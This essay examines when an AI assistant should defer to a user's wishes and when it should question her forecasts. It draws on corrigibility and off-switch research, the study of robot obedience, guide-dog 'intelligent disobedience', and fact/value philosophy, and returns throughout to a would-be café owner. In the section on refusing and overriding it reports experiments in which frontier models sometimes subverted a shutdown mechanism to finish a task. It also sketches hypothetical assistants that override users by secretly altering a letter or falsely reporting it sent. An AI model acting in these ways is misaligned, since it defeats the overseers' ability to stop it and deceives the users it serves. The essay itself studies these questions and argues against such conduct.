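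They left the problem open, and later researchers have proposed answers. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to turn nearly any goal into a version that accepts correction, without losing performance. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give the shutdown instruction strict priority over the task, so that no gain on the task can outweigh it. They also proved that when the human is fallible, a robot will stay under her supervision only if it models its uncertainty about her values, which a system that produces a single best guess doesn't do.

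Paul Christiano's 2017 account of corrigibility avoids much of this machinery. He argued that a machine should switch off when its overseer presses the button because the overseer wants it to, which is easy to predict. An assistant can be very unsure how much the café owner minds debt and still know that she doesn't want it to mislead her or carry on after she says "stop". Christiano also argued that a machine with a roughly correct picture of a person's wishes would expect that person to want the picture improved, so it would help them correct it. He acknowledged that a learned system might still predict those wishes badly in unfamiliar situations.

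This account fits ordinary users better than the off-switch game does, because the assistant's reason to defer doesn't weaken as it becomes more confident in its forecast about the café. The assistant can be 99% sure that the café will fail and equally sure that the user would object if it secretly held back her letter.

### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) measures what people give up when a machine always obeys. It compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers its owner's values from her orders and does what best serves them. The owner knows her own values but sometimes gives the wrong order. If the second robot's model of her is right and it makes the best use of her orders, it never does worse on average than the obedient robot, and it does better unless she is perfectly rational. To do better, it must sometimes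 disobey. As it learns, it comes to follow her orders only when they are the best ones.

The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something she cares about. Suppose an assistant models jobs only by pay and hours. The café owner could stay in the office for £40,000 and 40 hours a week, manage a bar for £30,000 and 60 hours, or run the café for £35,000 and 50 hours. The café is halfway between the other two, so no way of weighing pay against hours makes it better than both. The assistant would always treat her choice to run the café as a mistake. The choice makes sense once the model includes the value she places on being her own boss.

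In simulations with ten options and ten relevant features, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model was missing some of those features obeyed less than it should have, and could leave its owner worse off than a blindly obedient robot would. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less damage. It made the robot more obedient, and the robot still ended up doing better than a blindly obedient one.

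Milli and colleagues also proposed a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same action if that order were its only evidence about the person's values. With a complete model, the two actions should nearly always match. If they often differ, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped when features were missing and did little harm when none were. They concluded that robots should eventually use discretion about orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

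The owner in their model makes random mistakes rather than holding a steady false belief, such as that most cafés last five years, which would push all her orders in the same direction. Whether a machine can separate such beliefs from her values is a further problem. Their robots also can't explain themselves. An assistant that disagrees with an order can say so and let her correct it, which gives some of the benefit of disobeying without the risk.

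### Refusing and overriding

Askell and colleagues ask Claude to defer in a way that doesn't depend on estimating anyone's error rate. When people with proper authority over Claude tell it to pause or to stop an action, it should comply and express any disagreement without trying to undermine the instruction. This applies even if Claude is confident in its reasoning, which is when a machine in the off-switch game has the least reason to wait. Anthropic says this is not blind obedience, and that supporting oversight doesn't mean doing whatever individual users say.

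The rule has good reason to treat stopping differently from acting. If the café owner halts an assistant halfway through a batch of supplier orders, she might lose a discount, but she can usually restart it. An order it sends against her wishes may be harder to undo. Stopping can still be dangerous, though. Soares and colleagues point out that a machine that suddenly stopped controlling heavy equipment on a building site could endanger people nearby. Current models also don't always follow the rule. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

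Guide dogs are a useful test of the deferential view because people train them to disobey. A blind handler chooses the destination and directs the dog along the route. If she thinks the road is clear and says "forward" when a car is coming, the dog acts on its own observation and stays where it is. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience.

This seems to support the split, since the dog defers on where to go and checks whether the way is safe. But its refusal is easier to justify than most refusals by an assistant. The dog can see a car that the handler can't. A needless refusal delays the handler by a few seconds, while a needed one may save her life. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a delay, refusing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a collision is above 1 in 10,000. The handler also chose to work with a dog trained to refuse, so the refusal carries out her earlier decision.

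The computer scientist Reuth Mirsky has argued for building this ability into machines. She and Peter Stone challenged researchers to build a robot that could do a guide dog's job, and her *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that AI teammates should be able to depart from instructions when following them would be unsafe or counterproductive. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) applies the same idea to a robot in an elderly care home. "Unsafe" has to be defined carefully there, because a resident who asks for a second slice of cake has a better claim to the robot's help than one who is about to take the wrong pills by mistake.

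An assistant that works on someone's computer can face a case much like the guide dog's. Suppose the café owner tells it to delete her old accounts because the backup has finished, but it can see that the backup failed. It should stop and tell her, because she almost certainly wants to keep the accounts and a short pause would be only a minor inconvenience. If she replies that she knows about the backup and wants them gone anyway, her instruction no longer depends on the mistake, and the assistant should delete them unless there is another reason not to, such as a legal duty to keep them.

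The resignation letter is different because the danger is a 70% chance of failure over five years, she has already heard the figure, and her decision depends partly on how much risk she will accept. The dog can warn its handler only by standing still, but the assistant can explain the odds in a sentence. After that, refusing to write the letter would only pressure her to change her mind, without telling her anything new.

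Even so, an open refusal would not usually override her, since she could write the letter herself in ten minutes. The assistant would override her if it falsely told her it had sent the letter, or if it quietly weakened the wording so that her employer took it for a complaint. In both cases it would replace her decision with its own and deprive her of the chance to respond.

Refusing her instruction becomes more like overriding it as she comes to depend on the assistant. If only the assistant can operate her business account, and it refuses to pay the lease deposit because it expects the café to fail, she may lose the premises before she can find another way to pay. Even though it refused openly, the effect is nearly the same as if it had cancelled the lease. An assistant with that much control should pay the deposit once she has heard the forecast and confirmed the instruction, or return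 control of the account in time for her to pay it herself.

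## The case for questioning stated preferences too

Suppose the café thrives, but two years later its owner wishes she had never opened it. She misses her colleagues and her free evenings, and she finds her customers more demanding than her old manager. She was right that the café would last but wrong about wanting to run one. An assistant that followed the split would have questioned her forecast and accepted her wish.

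Some critics think an assistant should question what users want as well as what they expect. They argue that people's wants often rest on false beliefs, that people are poor at predicting what they will like, and that they give inaccurate reasons for their choices.

### Wants that depend on beliefs

The café owner may want a café partly because she thinks owners choose their own hours. If she learned that most work six days a week, she might want it less. The economist John Harsanyi allowed for this in "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977). He separated a person's manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour and may rest on errors, from her true preferences. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

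Harsanyi didn't mean this as a licence for other people to impose their values. He held that a person's own wants are the ultimate test of what is good for her. On his account, if her wish for a café is a mistake, that is because it conflicts with other things she wants more deeply.

The philosopher Peter Railton gave a slightly different test in "Moral Realism" (1986). He described Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated. Milk would make him worse, and clear fluids would help. Railton asked what Lonnie, if he fully understood his condition, would want his actual self to want, and the answer is clear fluids. Railton's test gives a different result from Harsanyi's when the person needs the missing knowledge itself. A café owner who already knew everything about bookkeeping wouldn't want to take a course in it, but she would want her actual,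 less informed self to take one.

Neither test is easy for an assistant to apply, because it would have to guess what the café owner would say if she were fully informed. Its developer couldn't check those guesses the way it can check predictions about café closures, by counting the cafés that closed. The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that full information may not even be possible, because not knowing the alternatives is part of what some lives are like. Someone who knew all the alternatives couldn't experience those lives from the inside.

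Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, ask for something more modest. They had found in earlier research that students' preferences about how to learn can rest on inaccurate folk theories, and that correcting the theories changes the preferences. They propose a condition called epistemic integrity, which covers the beliefs that influence what a person wants. If b is such a belief and E(b) measures its error, an AI system must act so that

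expected E(b) after the interaction ≤ E(b) before it

The condition covers only factual errors, not moral disagreements. For forecasts, Kanwal and Tran suggest measuring error with a rule such as the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Suppose the café's real chance of lasting is 30%. The owner's forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.2² + 0.7 × 0.8² = 0.46, where lower is better. If the assistant's enthusiasm raises her forecast to 90%, her score worsens to 0.57 and the assistant has broken the condition. If the register lowers her forecast to 50%, her score improves to 0.25.

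But an assistant that said nothing would leave her at 0.46 and still satisfy the condition. Kanwal and Tran allow a system to reduce such errors where it has reliable evidence, but they don't require it. Their condition demands less here than the split, under which the assistant should tell her about the register.

### Predicting what one will like

Wanting the café for the life it would give her means predicting how that life would feel. Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues found large errors in predictions of this kind in "Immune Neglect" (1998). In one study, students with partners predicted that their general happiness after a break-up would average about 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Students whose relationships had ended reported an average of about 5.4.

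In another of the studies, assistant professors predicted their happiness in the first few years after a tenure decision. They expected to average about 5.9 if they got tenure and 3.4 if they didn't. Among people who had recently had a decision, those with tenure averaged about 5.2 and those without it about 4.7, a gap of about half a point instead of the predicted 2.5.

Gilbert and Wilson thought that people overlook how well they come to terms with bad news, and that they picture an event on its own and forget that the rest of life will carry on around it. They later worked with Elizabeth Dunn to study students whose university assigned them to houses by lottery. The students expected a desirable house to make them much happier than an undesirable one, but a year later the two groups were about equally happy.

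Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that much of the error in people's predictions of their feelings came from how researchers asked the questions. Someone can feel wretched whenever she thinks about a lost election but fine the rest of the day. If researchers ask her beforehand how she will feel, she may predict her feelings about the election. If they later ask how she is feeling in general, she answers a different question. When Levine and colleagues asked people about their feelings towards an election result or an exam grade both before and after the event, the predictions were accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied that other studies had avoided the ambiguity and still found exaggerated predictions.

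A separate meta-analysis by Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling (2012) found that people who predicted stronger reactions did tend to have them, with an average correlation of about 0.28. So people's predictions contain some information about their later feelings, but not much.

Even if the errors are large, an assistant can't tell from that which way to correct a particular user. The café owner's ratings of 100 for success and −60 for failure put her turning point at 37.5%. If both outcomes would affect her half as much as she expects, the ratings become 50 and −30, and the turning point doesn't change. If she has exaggerated only how bad failure would be, and its rating should be −30, the turning point falls to about 23% and a 30% chance of success is good enough. If she has exaggerated only how good success would be, and its rating should be 50, the turning point rises to about 55%.

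People in the tenure study overestimated how much the bad result would affect their happiness by 1.3 points, and the good result by 0.7. If the same were true of cafés, it would be a reason for her to open hers. An assistant that cited this research to talk her out of opening would be applying only the correction that supported its own view.

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested whether people can tell which of an AI's suggestions will help them. They used 300 multi-step maths and trivia questions, each with two AI-written plans for solving it. For each question they were given, the 126 participants first picked the plan they thought would help them answer more accurately or quickly, then followed one of the two, chosen at random. Balepur and colleagues scored each plan by the accuracy and speed of the people who used it, after allowing for differences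 in skill.

The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one 52.0% of the time in maths and 55.7% in trivia, compared with 50% for guessing. People also weren't good at picking what suited them individually, since they did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen. They tended to prefer shorter plans. For one question about the director Andrew Stanton's notable works, they preferred a plan that told them to look for his "biggest box office hit", but it led several of them to an irrelevant page. The duller plan told them to find his major films and worked better.

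This is strong evidence against treating a user's choice between plans as proof of which plan is better. But Balepur and colleagues had asked for a prediction, and everyone agreed that the goal was to answer correctly and quickly. An assistant that defers to users on their intentions and checks their predictions would already check this kind of choice. The assistant also has little reason to trust its own judgement instead. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked the more helpful plan 58.7% of the time in maths and 56.3% in trivia. Balepur and colleagues also warn that optimising only for helpfulness could become paternalistic.

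### Misreporting one's reasons

In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. The shoppers said they had chosen on quality, and when the researchers asked whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an observer would.

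The shoppers were wrong about why they chose a pair, but wanting it was not a mistake, because none of the others was better. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. The café owner could therefore be right that she wants the café even if she is wrong that her reason is independence, when a friend's success actually prompted her interest.

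Choice-blindness experiments come closer to casting doubt on the wants themselves. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Many explained their choice by citing details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

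Hall and colleagues ran a similar experiment before a Swedish general election, secretly altering people's answers to a political survey so that the total favoured the opposing coalition. People corrected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% endorsed the altered result. It would be hard to dismiss this as indifference between two similar photographs. But the participants had given their own answers, and the experimenters misled them about what those were. The experiment is evidence that people can be led to defend a view they didn't express, not that their original view was wrong.

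An assistant could also change a user's preferences by misreporting them. In a later experiment, Johansson and colleagues found that people came to prefer faces they had been tricked into thinking they'd chosen. Suppose an assistant with a long memory tells the café owner that she has always cared most about income, when she wrote "independence". She may accept the mistake, defend it and start to plan around it. The assistant should show her what she wrote and let her correct it.

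Asking people to justify what they want can also do harm. In a 1993 experiment, Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home, but first asked some of them to write down why they liked or disliked the posters. The students who wrote down reasons chose different kinds of poster from the others and were less satisfied with them a few weeks later. People may choose based on the reasons that are easiest to state. An assistant that made the café owner defend her wish to be her own boss might lead her to replace it with a preference that is easier to justify but suits her less.

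### Correct the belief, then ask again

An assistant can try to correct these errors and still let users decide what they want. If the café owner thinks owners choose their own hours, the assistant can tell her what hours owners report working, ask whether she still wants the café, and accept her answer.

The same method works for predictions about what people will like. Gilbert and colleagues (2009) asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a speed date with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and profile, and others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Seeing the other woman's rating cut the error by about half. So the assistant could find out what café owners say about their second year and tell her. Wilson and colleagues found that football fans made more moderate predictions about how a result would affect them if they first thought about what else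 they would be doing that week. So the assistant could also ask her to describe an ordinary Tuesday at the café, including the hours after closing.

The assistant has reason to accept her revised answer partly because it has no better source. Reports from other owners are about other people, and she may hate having a manager more than most owners do. A friend who thinks he knows what she really wants can also misjudge her, but that affects one life, whereas a developer that trained an assistant to second-guess what users want would apply its idea of a good life to everyone who used the assistant. OpenAI gave a related reason for not training its models to choose which instructions to obey by the company's view of what is good for society, saying that this would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

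Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that human preferences are the wrong target for AI. They want developers to train for competence, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. A business plan, for example, should be judged by whether it produces a viable business, not by whether the customer liked reading it. Their proposal, like this method, still lets the user's goal determine which outcome counts. They mainly criticize what people reward in the moment, such as flattery, which they contrast with the accuracy people say they want. Where people weigh legitimate values differently, such as growth against conservation, they want AI to adapt.

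Kazeev and Phan also rule out deceiving users for their own good. They point out that an AI rewarded only for good outcomes could learn to exaggerate how well a treatment works so that patients take it, or to leave out facts so that someone abandons a doomed business plan. They call sycophancy and paternalism "mirror images", because one deceives people to win their approval and the other to improve their lives. An assistant can choose which facts to tell the café owner first, but it can't invent or distort facts to keep her in her job.

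They are less confident about asking again. They say that asking "what would you prefer if this belief turned out to be false?" is better than taking people's reactions at face value, but that the user's existing beliefs can still distort the answer. Someone who is certain that her café will succeed may say she'd still want to open it with a 30% chance of success because she doesn't really imagine failing.

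People can also revise an answer because of advice rather than facts. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026. They told one group the past rate of inflation, gave a second up to five minutes to discuss it with an AI assistant, did both with a third, and did neither with a fourth. The AI generally recommended cutting back. The conversations changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their uncertainty and their understanding of the economics largely unchanged. Someone who revised her spending plans hadn't necessarily learned anything that justified the change, though she may have learned how to act on what she already believed.

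Users may not notice that this is happening. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studied how people consult AI on subjective personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. In 68,000 prompts from public collections, this use grew between 2023 and 2026. The study also analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people, many of whom hadn't realised how often they consulted AI this way and were unhappy about it once they saw the analysis. Their reaction is a small example of the method working, because they learned a fact about their own behaviour and then judged it for themselves.

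To keep the café owner's second answer her own, the assistant can give her the facts first and recommend something only if she asks. It should also ask again only once for each new fact, because asking until she gave up on the café would be wearing her down. Kanwal and Tran propose a limit on influence that addresses part of this problem. They compare how a person's preferences develop with the AI system to how they would have developed under some baseline, and they cap both the total difference and the size of any single step. Choosing the baseline is hard, as they acknowledge, since a tutor ought to change what a student cares about more than a search engine does.

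The method has most trouble with wants that people have shaped to fit poor circumstances. Suppose a woman's family has always told her that running a business is for men, and she tells the assistant that she only wants to help out in her brother's café. There may be no single false belief to correct. Kanwal and Tran note that feminist scholars reject taking such preferences at face value, and they concede that using no intervention as the baseline would preserve the problem. The assistant can still mention that she could apply for the lease herself and ask whether that interests her. If she says no, the assistant could be mistaken in believing her, but I can't see what would entitle it to act on a different answer.

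### The sleepless user who wants to fly to Iceland

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a case that this method can't handle as it stands. A user who hasn't slept for two nights says they feel incredible and "closer to universal truths". They want to see the Northern Lights in Iceland to "connect the final dots", and ask for the cheapest direct flights tomorrow. In the reply that OpenAI approves, the assistant acknowledges the user's energy, mentions the lack of sleep and says that this may be an impulsive decision. It suggests rest and encourages the user to talk to a mental-health professional or someone they trust, but doesn't list any flights. OpenAI rejects a reply that celebrates the user's energy and lists flights. The example comes under a rule that neither users nor developers can override.

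If the assistant strictly defers to users on their intentions and checks only their predictions, it should just search for flights. The user has stated a want and a plan, and Iceland is a sensible place to look for the Northern Lights. Correcting a belief won't help much, because no travel information could settle whether the trip will connect the final dots. Asking the user again right away would probably get the same answer.

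The plan's strangeness or expense can't justify an exception, since people are entitled to strange and expensive holidays. The chance that the user may regret the trip isn't enough either, since under OpenAI's 2026 revision, models should not treat a predicted change of mind as a decision.

Harsanyi required good information, careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice, and the third condition gives a better reason. Feeling full of energy after two nights without sleep, and sensing that some great truth is near, is a recognised warning sign of mania, which can impair the judgement needed to decide on such a trip. Moran based people's authority over their intentions on their deliberation, so that authority is weaker if illness has disrupted the deliberation. Doctors make a similar distinction when they assess a patient's capacity to decide. According to Newsroom America,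 the 2026 revision describes facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A pause can serve that aim when a person's ability to choose seems to be failing.

To keep the exception narrow, the assistant needs evidence about the user's condition other than its own dislike of the plan, such as the two sleepless nights. If a well-rested novelist wanted to fly to Iceland tomorrow to work out the end of a plot, the assistant should find the flights. The café owner's excitement about resigning isn't evidence about her capacity to decide. In its work on sensitive conversations, OpenAI separates signs of serious emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, from less severe signals, such as isolated delusions, and says the clinicians it consulted supported its areas of focus.

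Even good evidence of psychosis or mania will produce many false alarms, because few users show signs of either. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users do, The Decoder reported. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that came to roughly 560,000 people. Suppose a model recognises 90% of such users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, 700 show the signs and the model flags 630 of them, but it also flags about 9,990 others, so only about 6% of the people it flags show the signs. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others, the figure would still be about 39%.

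The response therefore has to be one that a healthy user could shrug off. A kind remark about sleep and a short delay would qualify, but contacting the user's family or locking their bank account would not. The delay should also depend on what the user has asked for. Withholding a list of fares offers little protection, because the list commits the user to nothing and they could find one themselves in a minute. The main benefit of withholding it is that the assistant doesn't help the plan along. The case for waiting is stronger when the request is to buy a non-refundable ticket for tomorrow, which is much harder to undo.

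The assistant should be open about the delay. It could say it is worried about the user's lack of sleep and would rather look at flights after the user has rested. Pretending there were no flights would be deceiving the user for their own good, which Kazeev and Phan rightly exclude.

OpenAI's example ends after one reply, so it doesn't cover what the assistant should do the next day. If the user returns after a night's sleep, no longer shows the warning signs and still wants to go, the assistant should look up the flights, even if it still thinks the trip is a waste of money. It was waiting because of the user's condition, which has changed. If the signs are still there, the assistant has reason to keep encouraging the user to see someone who can assess them in person, since it can't do that from a few messages.

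## The objection that facts and values do not come apart

The views described so far depend on an assistant being able to tell which of a user's claims are forecasts. Critics doubt that it can, because people often predict something and evaluate it in the same sentence.

Suppose the café owner is visiting a coffee roaster forty miles from home. The temperature is dropping below freezing, and she has booked a hotel room in case the roads are bad. She tells her assistant, "It's safe to drive home tonight, so cancel the room." The assistant should check this statement if it is a forecast, but take her word for it if it expresses how much risk she will accept. Her statement is a mixed claim, meaning that it contains both a forecast and a value judgement.

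### Taking "it's safe" apart

Her sentence depends on how likely a crash is, how bad it would be, and how high a chance of one she will accept. Some illustrative numbers show how these fit together. Suppose she rates staying at the hotel at 0, getting home tonight at 1 and crashing at −2,000. If p is the probability of a crash, driving is worth

(1 − p) × 1 − 2,000p = 1 − 2,001p

so she should drive if the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 2,000. If that chance is normally 1 in 20,000 and ice makes it five times as high, it rises to 1 in 4,000 and she should still go. If ice makes it twenty times as high, it is 1 in 1,000 and she should stay. The assistant can look up the road temperature and correct her estimate of p without changing the −2,000.

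Each step of the calculation involves assumptions, though. To estimate the probability, someone has to decide what counts as a crash, because sliding gently into a hedge is much more likely than hitting a lorry. She may also mean "safe" to rule out a night stuck in a snowdrift, which isn't a crash.

The utility of −2,000 is an average over very different accidents. It also counts only the harm to her, though she might hit a cyclist. She has authority over how much risk to take with her own life, but not over how much the cyclist's injuries matter, so the assistant can't defer to her on all the utilities.

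The threshold is the hardest part to translate. In the calculation, it depends on how much she would gain by driving. If her daughter were ill at home, she might rate getting there tonight at 10, and the threshold would rise to about 1 in 200. She would have a better reason to drive, but the road would be no safer. She might well say, "It isn't safe, but I'm going." So "safe" seems to refer to a rough shared standard of acceptable risk, and replacing it with "worth the risk" loses that meaning. She also may not have a precise threshold in mind.

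A project report published on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, argues that risk and safety are thick concepts, which combine description with evaluation, and that nobody can reduce them to description alone. That seems right about the word "safe", but the assistant can still state the probability of a particular kind of crash without using the word.

### Putnam on "cruel"

The best-known attack on the division comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2002). Putnam rejected the idea that facts and values are separate realms, with only facts open to rational argument. One of his main examples was the word "cruel", which a historian can use to describe an emperor and a parent can use to condemn a teacher.

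Defenders of the dichotomy have tried to separate such words into a description and an evaluation. On one proposal, "cruel" means "causing deep suffering", with disapproval added. Putnam replied that this description picks out the wrong acts. Before anaesthesia, surgeons caused terrible pain but were not normally being cruel. Someone who corrupts a talented young person to stop them from fulfilling their promise may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Putnam concluded that people can't use the word well unless they can at least imagine the evaluative outlook behind it.

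The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* describes a related argument by John McDowell. If the descriptive part of a thick concept could be separated from the evaluative part, an outsider could learn which things the concept applies to without understanding what its users care about. McDowell thought no outsider could do this, so he concluded that the two parts can't be separated.

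One reply is that a concept can have separate descriptive and evaluative parts even if the descriptive part doesn't determine where the concept applies. Stephan Burton suggested that a thick term means something like "bad in virtue of some particular instance of" a description. On this account, calling an act selfish means saying it is bad because of the particular way someone put themselves first. An outsider who knew only the description would often misapply the word, because not every case of putting oneself first is bad.

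This reply works well for "safe". Someone who knew the crash rate for every road in the county still couldn't predict which journeys the café owner would call safe, because that also depends on which harms she has in mind and how much risk she accepts. Neither affects the accuracy of the crash rates. "Cruel" is harder to divide into fact and value because it has no obvious equivalent of the crash rate.

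Putnam accepted that people can usefully distinguish ethical judgements from other kinds. He compared this to distinguishing chemical judgements from the rest, which is often helpful but doesn't divide reality in two. An assistant needs only this modest distinction to check crash rates while letting the user decide how much risk is acceptable.

His argument does rule out a version of the split in which calling something a value judgement ends the discussion, a habit he complained about. An assistant shouldn't treat the café owner's tolerance for risk as beyond discussion. It could ask whether she would want her daughter to make the same drive, and then let her decide.

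### How much evidence is enough

A second argument applies even to sentences with no evaluative words. Suppose she says, "The council has gritted the road", and the assistant finds a notice that the gritting lorries were due out at six. It has to decide whether the notice is enough evidence to rely on.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists face this decision whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to judge how much is enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should demand far more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

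The calculation is the same as for the café owner's turning point. If wrongly clearing the drug is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the probability that it is safe has to be above 99.9% to justify clearing it.

Richard Jeffrey thought scientists could avoid the problem by not accepting hypotheses at all. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he imagined a doctor deciding whether to vaccinate a child against polio and a vet deciding whether to give a monkey vaccine from the same batch. The evidence that the batch is free of live virus might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child. A scientist can't serve both by declaring the batch acceptable or unacceptable, but can tell them the probability that it is free of live virus and let each decide according to what is at stake.

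An assistant has a particularly good reason to follow Jeffrey's advice, because many people may ask it about the same road. If it tells them all that the road is safe, it applies the same threshold for acceptable risk to a father with a newborn in the car and a paramedic on the way to an emergency. They can each apply their own threshold if the assistant gives them the chance of a crash instead.

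Rudner had already considered this reply. He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability of 80% thereby accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 80%, so the question of how much evidence is enough arises again. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he admitted that Rudner's objection was one of the weightiest difficulties for his view. Another was that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without saying how probable they are.

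Jeffrey is right that being 80% confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's own confidence. But an assistant has to tell the user something. Suppose its evidence about tonight's drive allows for a crash risk anywhere from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 1,000. It could report a middle figure, 1 in 4,000, which favours driving, or the most cautious one, 1 in 1,000, which favours staying. It could also give the whole range, or look for better evidence before answering.

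Steele defends Rudner's conclusion in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, partly by arguing that the form in which advisers must report their results forces them to make value judgements. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) likewise argue in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

Rudner's answer therefore shows that reporting a probability doesn't remove value judgements altogether. But reporting one can make them matter much less. If every reasonable estimate for tonight were between 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 4,000, the assistant's choice of figure wouldn't affect whether the café owner should drive.

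### Choices made before there is a probability

Value judgements can also affect the evidence used to estimate a probability. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, examined research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. In a study published in 1978, toxicologists gave rats different doses for two years and looked for tumours. Pathologists evaluated the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times and reached different counts. In the 1990 evaluation, which the paper industry requested, seven pathologists settled their disagreements by majority vote.

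A pathologist who classes borderline growths as harmless may make dioxin look safer than it is, which could expose the public to more of it, while classing them as cancerous may make it look more dangerous than it is, which could burden industry with unnecessary rules. Researchers often handle this kind of problem by hiding which animals received which dose, but that couldn't fully work here because the livers from the higher-dose groups showed visible signs of poisoning.

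Scientists also disagreed about whether low doses were harmless. The rats had no significant increase in tumours at the lowest dose. But with only 50 female rats at each dose, the study couldn't have detected a one-percentage-point increase, which would matter a great deal in a population of millions. Countries that assumed there was a harmless dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't, such as the United States.

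Douglas argued that people who use scientific advice can't correct for such choices if they never learn about them. This is a serious problem for Jeffrey's proposal, because a user who receives only a final probability can't tell which borderline cases went into it.

On Douglas's account, values help determine how much evidence to demand, given what would happen if the conclusion were wrong. She thought these consequences matter little when there is almost no chance of error. But she didn't treat values as evidence that a conclusion is true, so her argument doesn't make the café owner's hopes evidence that cafés last.

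### The choices behind the 30%

The assistant's forecast for the café could involve similar choices. Suppose the register lists 100 comparable cafés. After five years, 30 are still trading under their first owner, 55 have closed, and 15 have been sold and are still open. The success rate is 30% if the assistant counts a sale as a failure and 45% if it counts a sale as a success. The café owner's turning point is 37.5%, so this choice reverses the advice.

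The register can't settle which count is right, because that depends on what she wants. If she hopes to run the café until she retires, selling it might be a disappointment. If she would be glad to build it up and sell it, a sale could be a success. The assistant can avoid choosing for her by treating a sale as a separate outcome. If she rates it at s, opening is worth

0.30 × 100 + 0.15 × s − 0.55 × 60 = 0.15s − 3

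which is positive if s is above 20. The assistant can then ask her how she would feel about selling. (In practice, it should also find out how many of the owners sold at a loss.)

Choosing a comparison group is more of a factual matter. The assistant could use all 100 cafés or only those most like hers, such as the ten run by first-time owners near a hospital. If five of those ten lasted, the rate is 50%, but it would have been 30% if two more had closed. The assistant can test which kind of group gave better forecasts in the past. If the test is inconclusive, the assistant should give her both figures, because choosing one would mean deciding for her whether it is worse to be too hopeful or too cautious.

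The assistant also chooses which outcomes to forecast. Whether a café survived is easy to look up in a business register, but its owner may care more about whether she can pay herself a salary or take Sundays off. A café can last five years without allowing either. If the assistant forecasts only survival, she may give survival more weight than she otherwise would.

Even the order of the facts can influence her. "Three in ten last" and "seven in ten don't" give the same information, but the first draws attention to success and the second to failure. The assistant can put both in one sentence. It should usually start with the outcome she asked about, then mention anything else that could change her decision.

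### When the assistant should ask

Because of mixed claims, an assistant can't sort whole sentences into forecasts to check and values to accept. If it treated "it's safe" purely as a forecast, it would impose its own standard of acceptable risk. If it treated the sentence purely as a preference, it would ignore the ice. It can still check the parts that evidence bears on, provided that it lets the user decide what those parts should measure. (Critics of a similar division between doctors and patients have also objected that facts and values are hard to separate.)

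The philosopher Anna Alexandrova has studied how scientists should handle mixed claims. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, she uses the term more narrowly, for empirical hypotheses in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. One of her examples is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being." Different psychologists define well-being as happiness, satisfaction with life or flourishing, and their choice limits what they can find. Researchers who measure only satisfaction can't identify people who complain constantly but are doing well.

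Scientists could address this by putting the definition into the claim, as in "If well-being means satisfaction with life, long commutes are associated with less of it." Alexandrova objects that they would still have to choose which definitions to study, and that members of a community disagree about what well-being is. She adds that scientists make value judgements throughout the research, and that what they learn about their subject often helps them make those judgements well.

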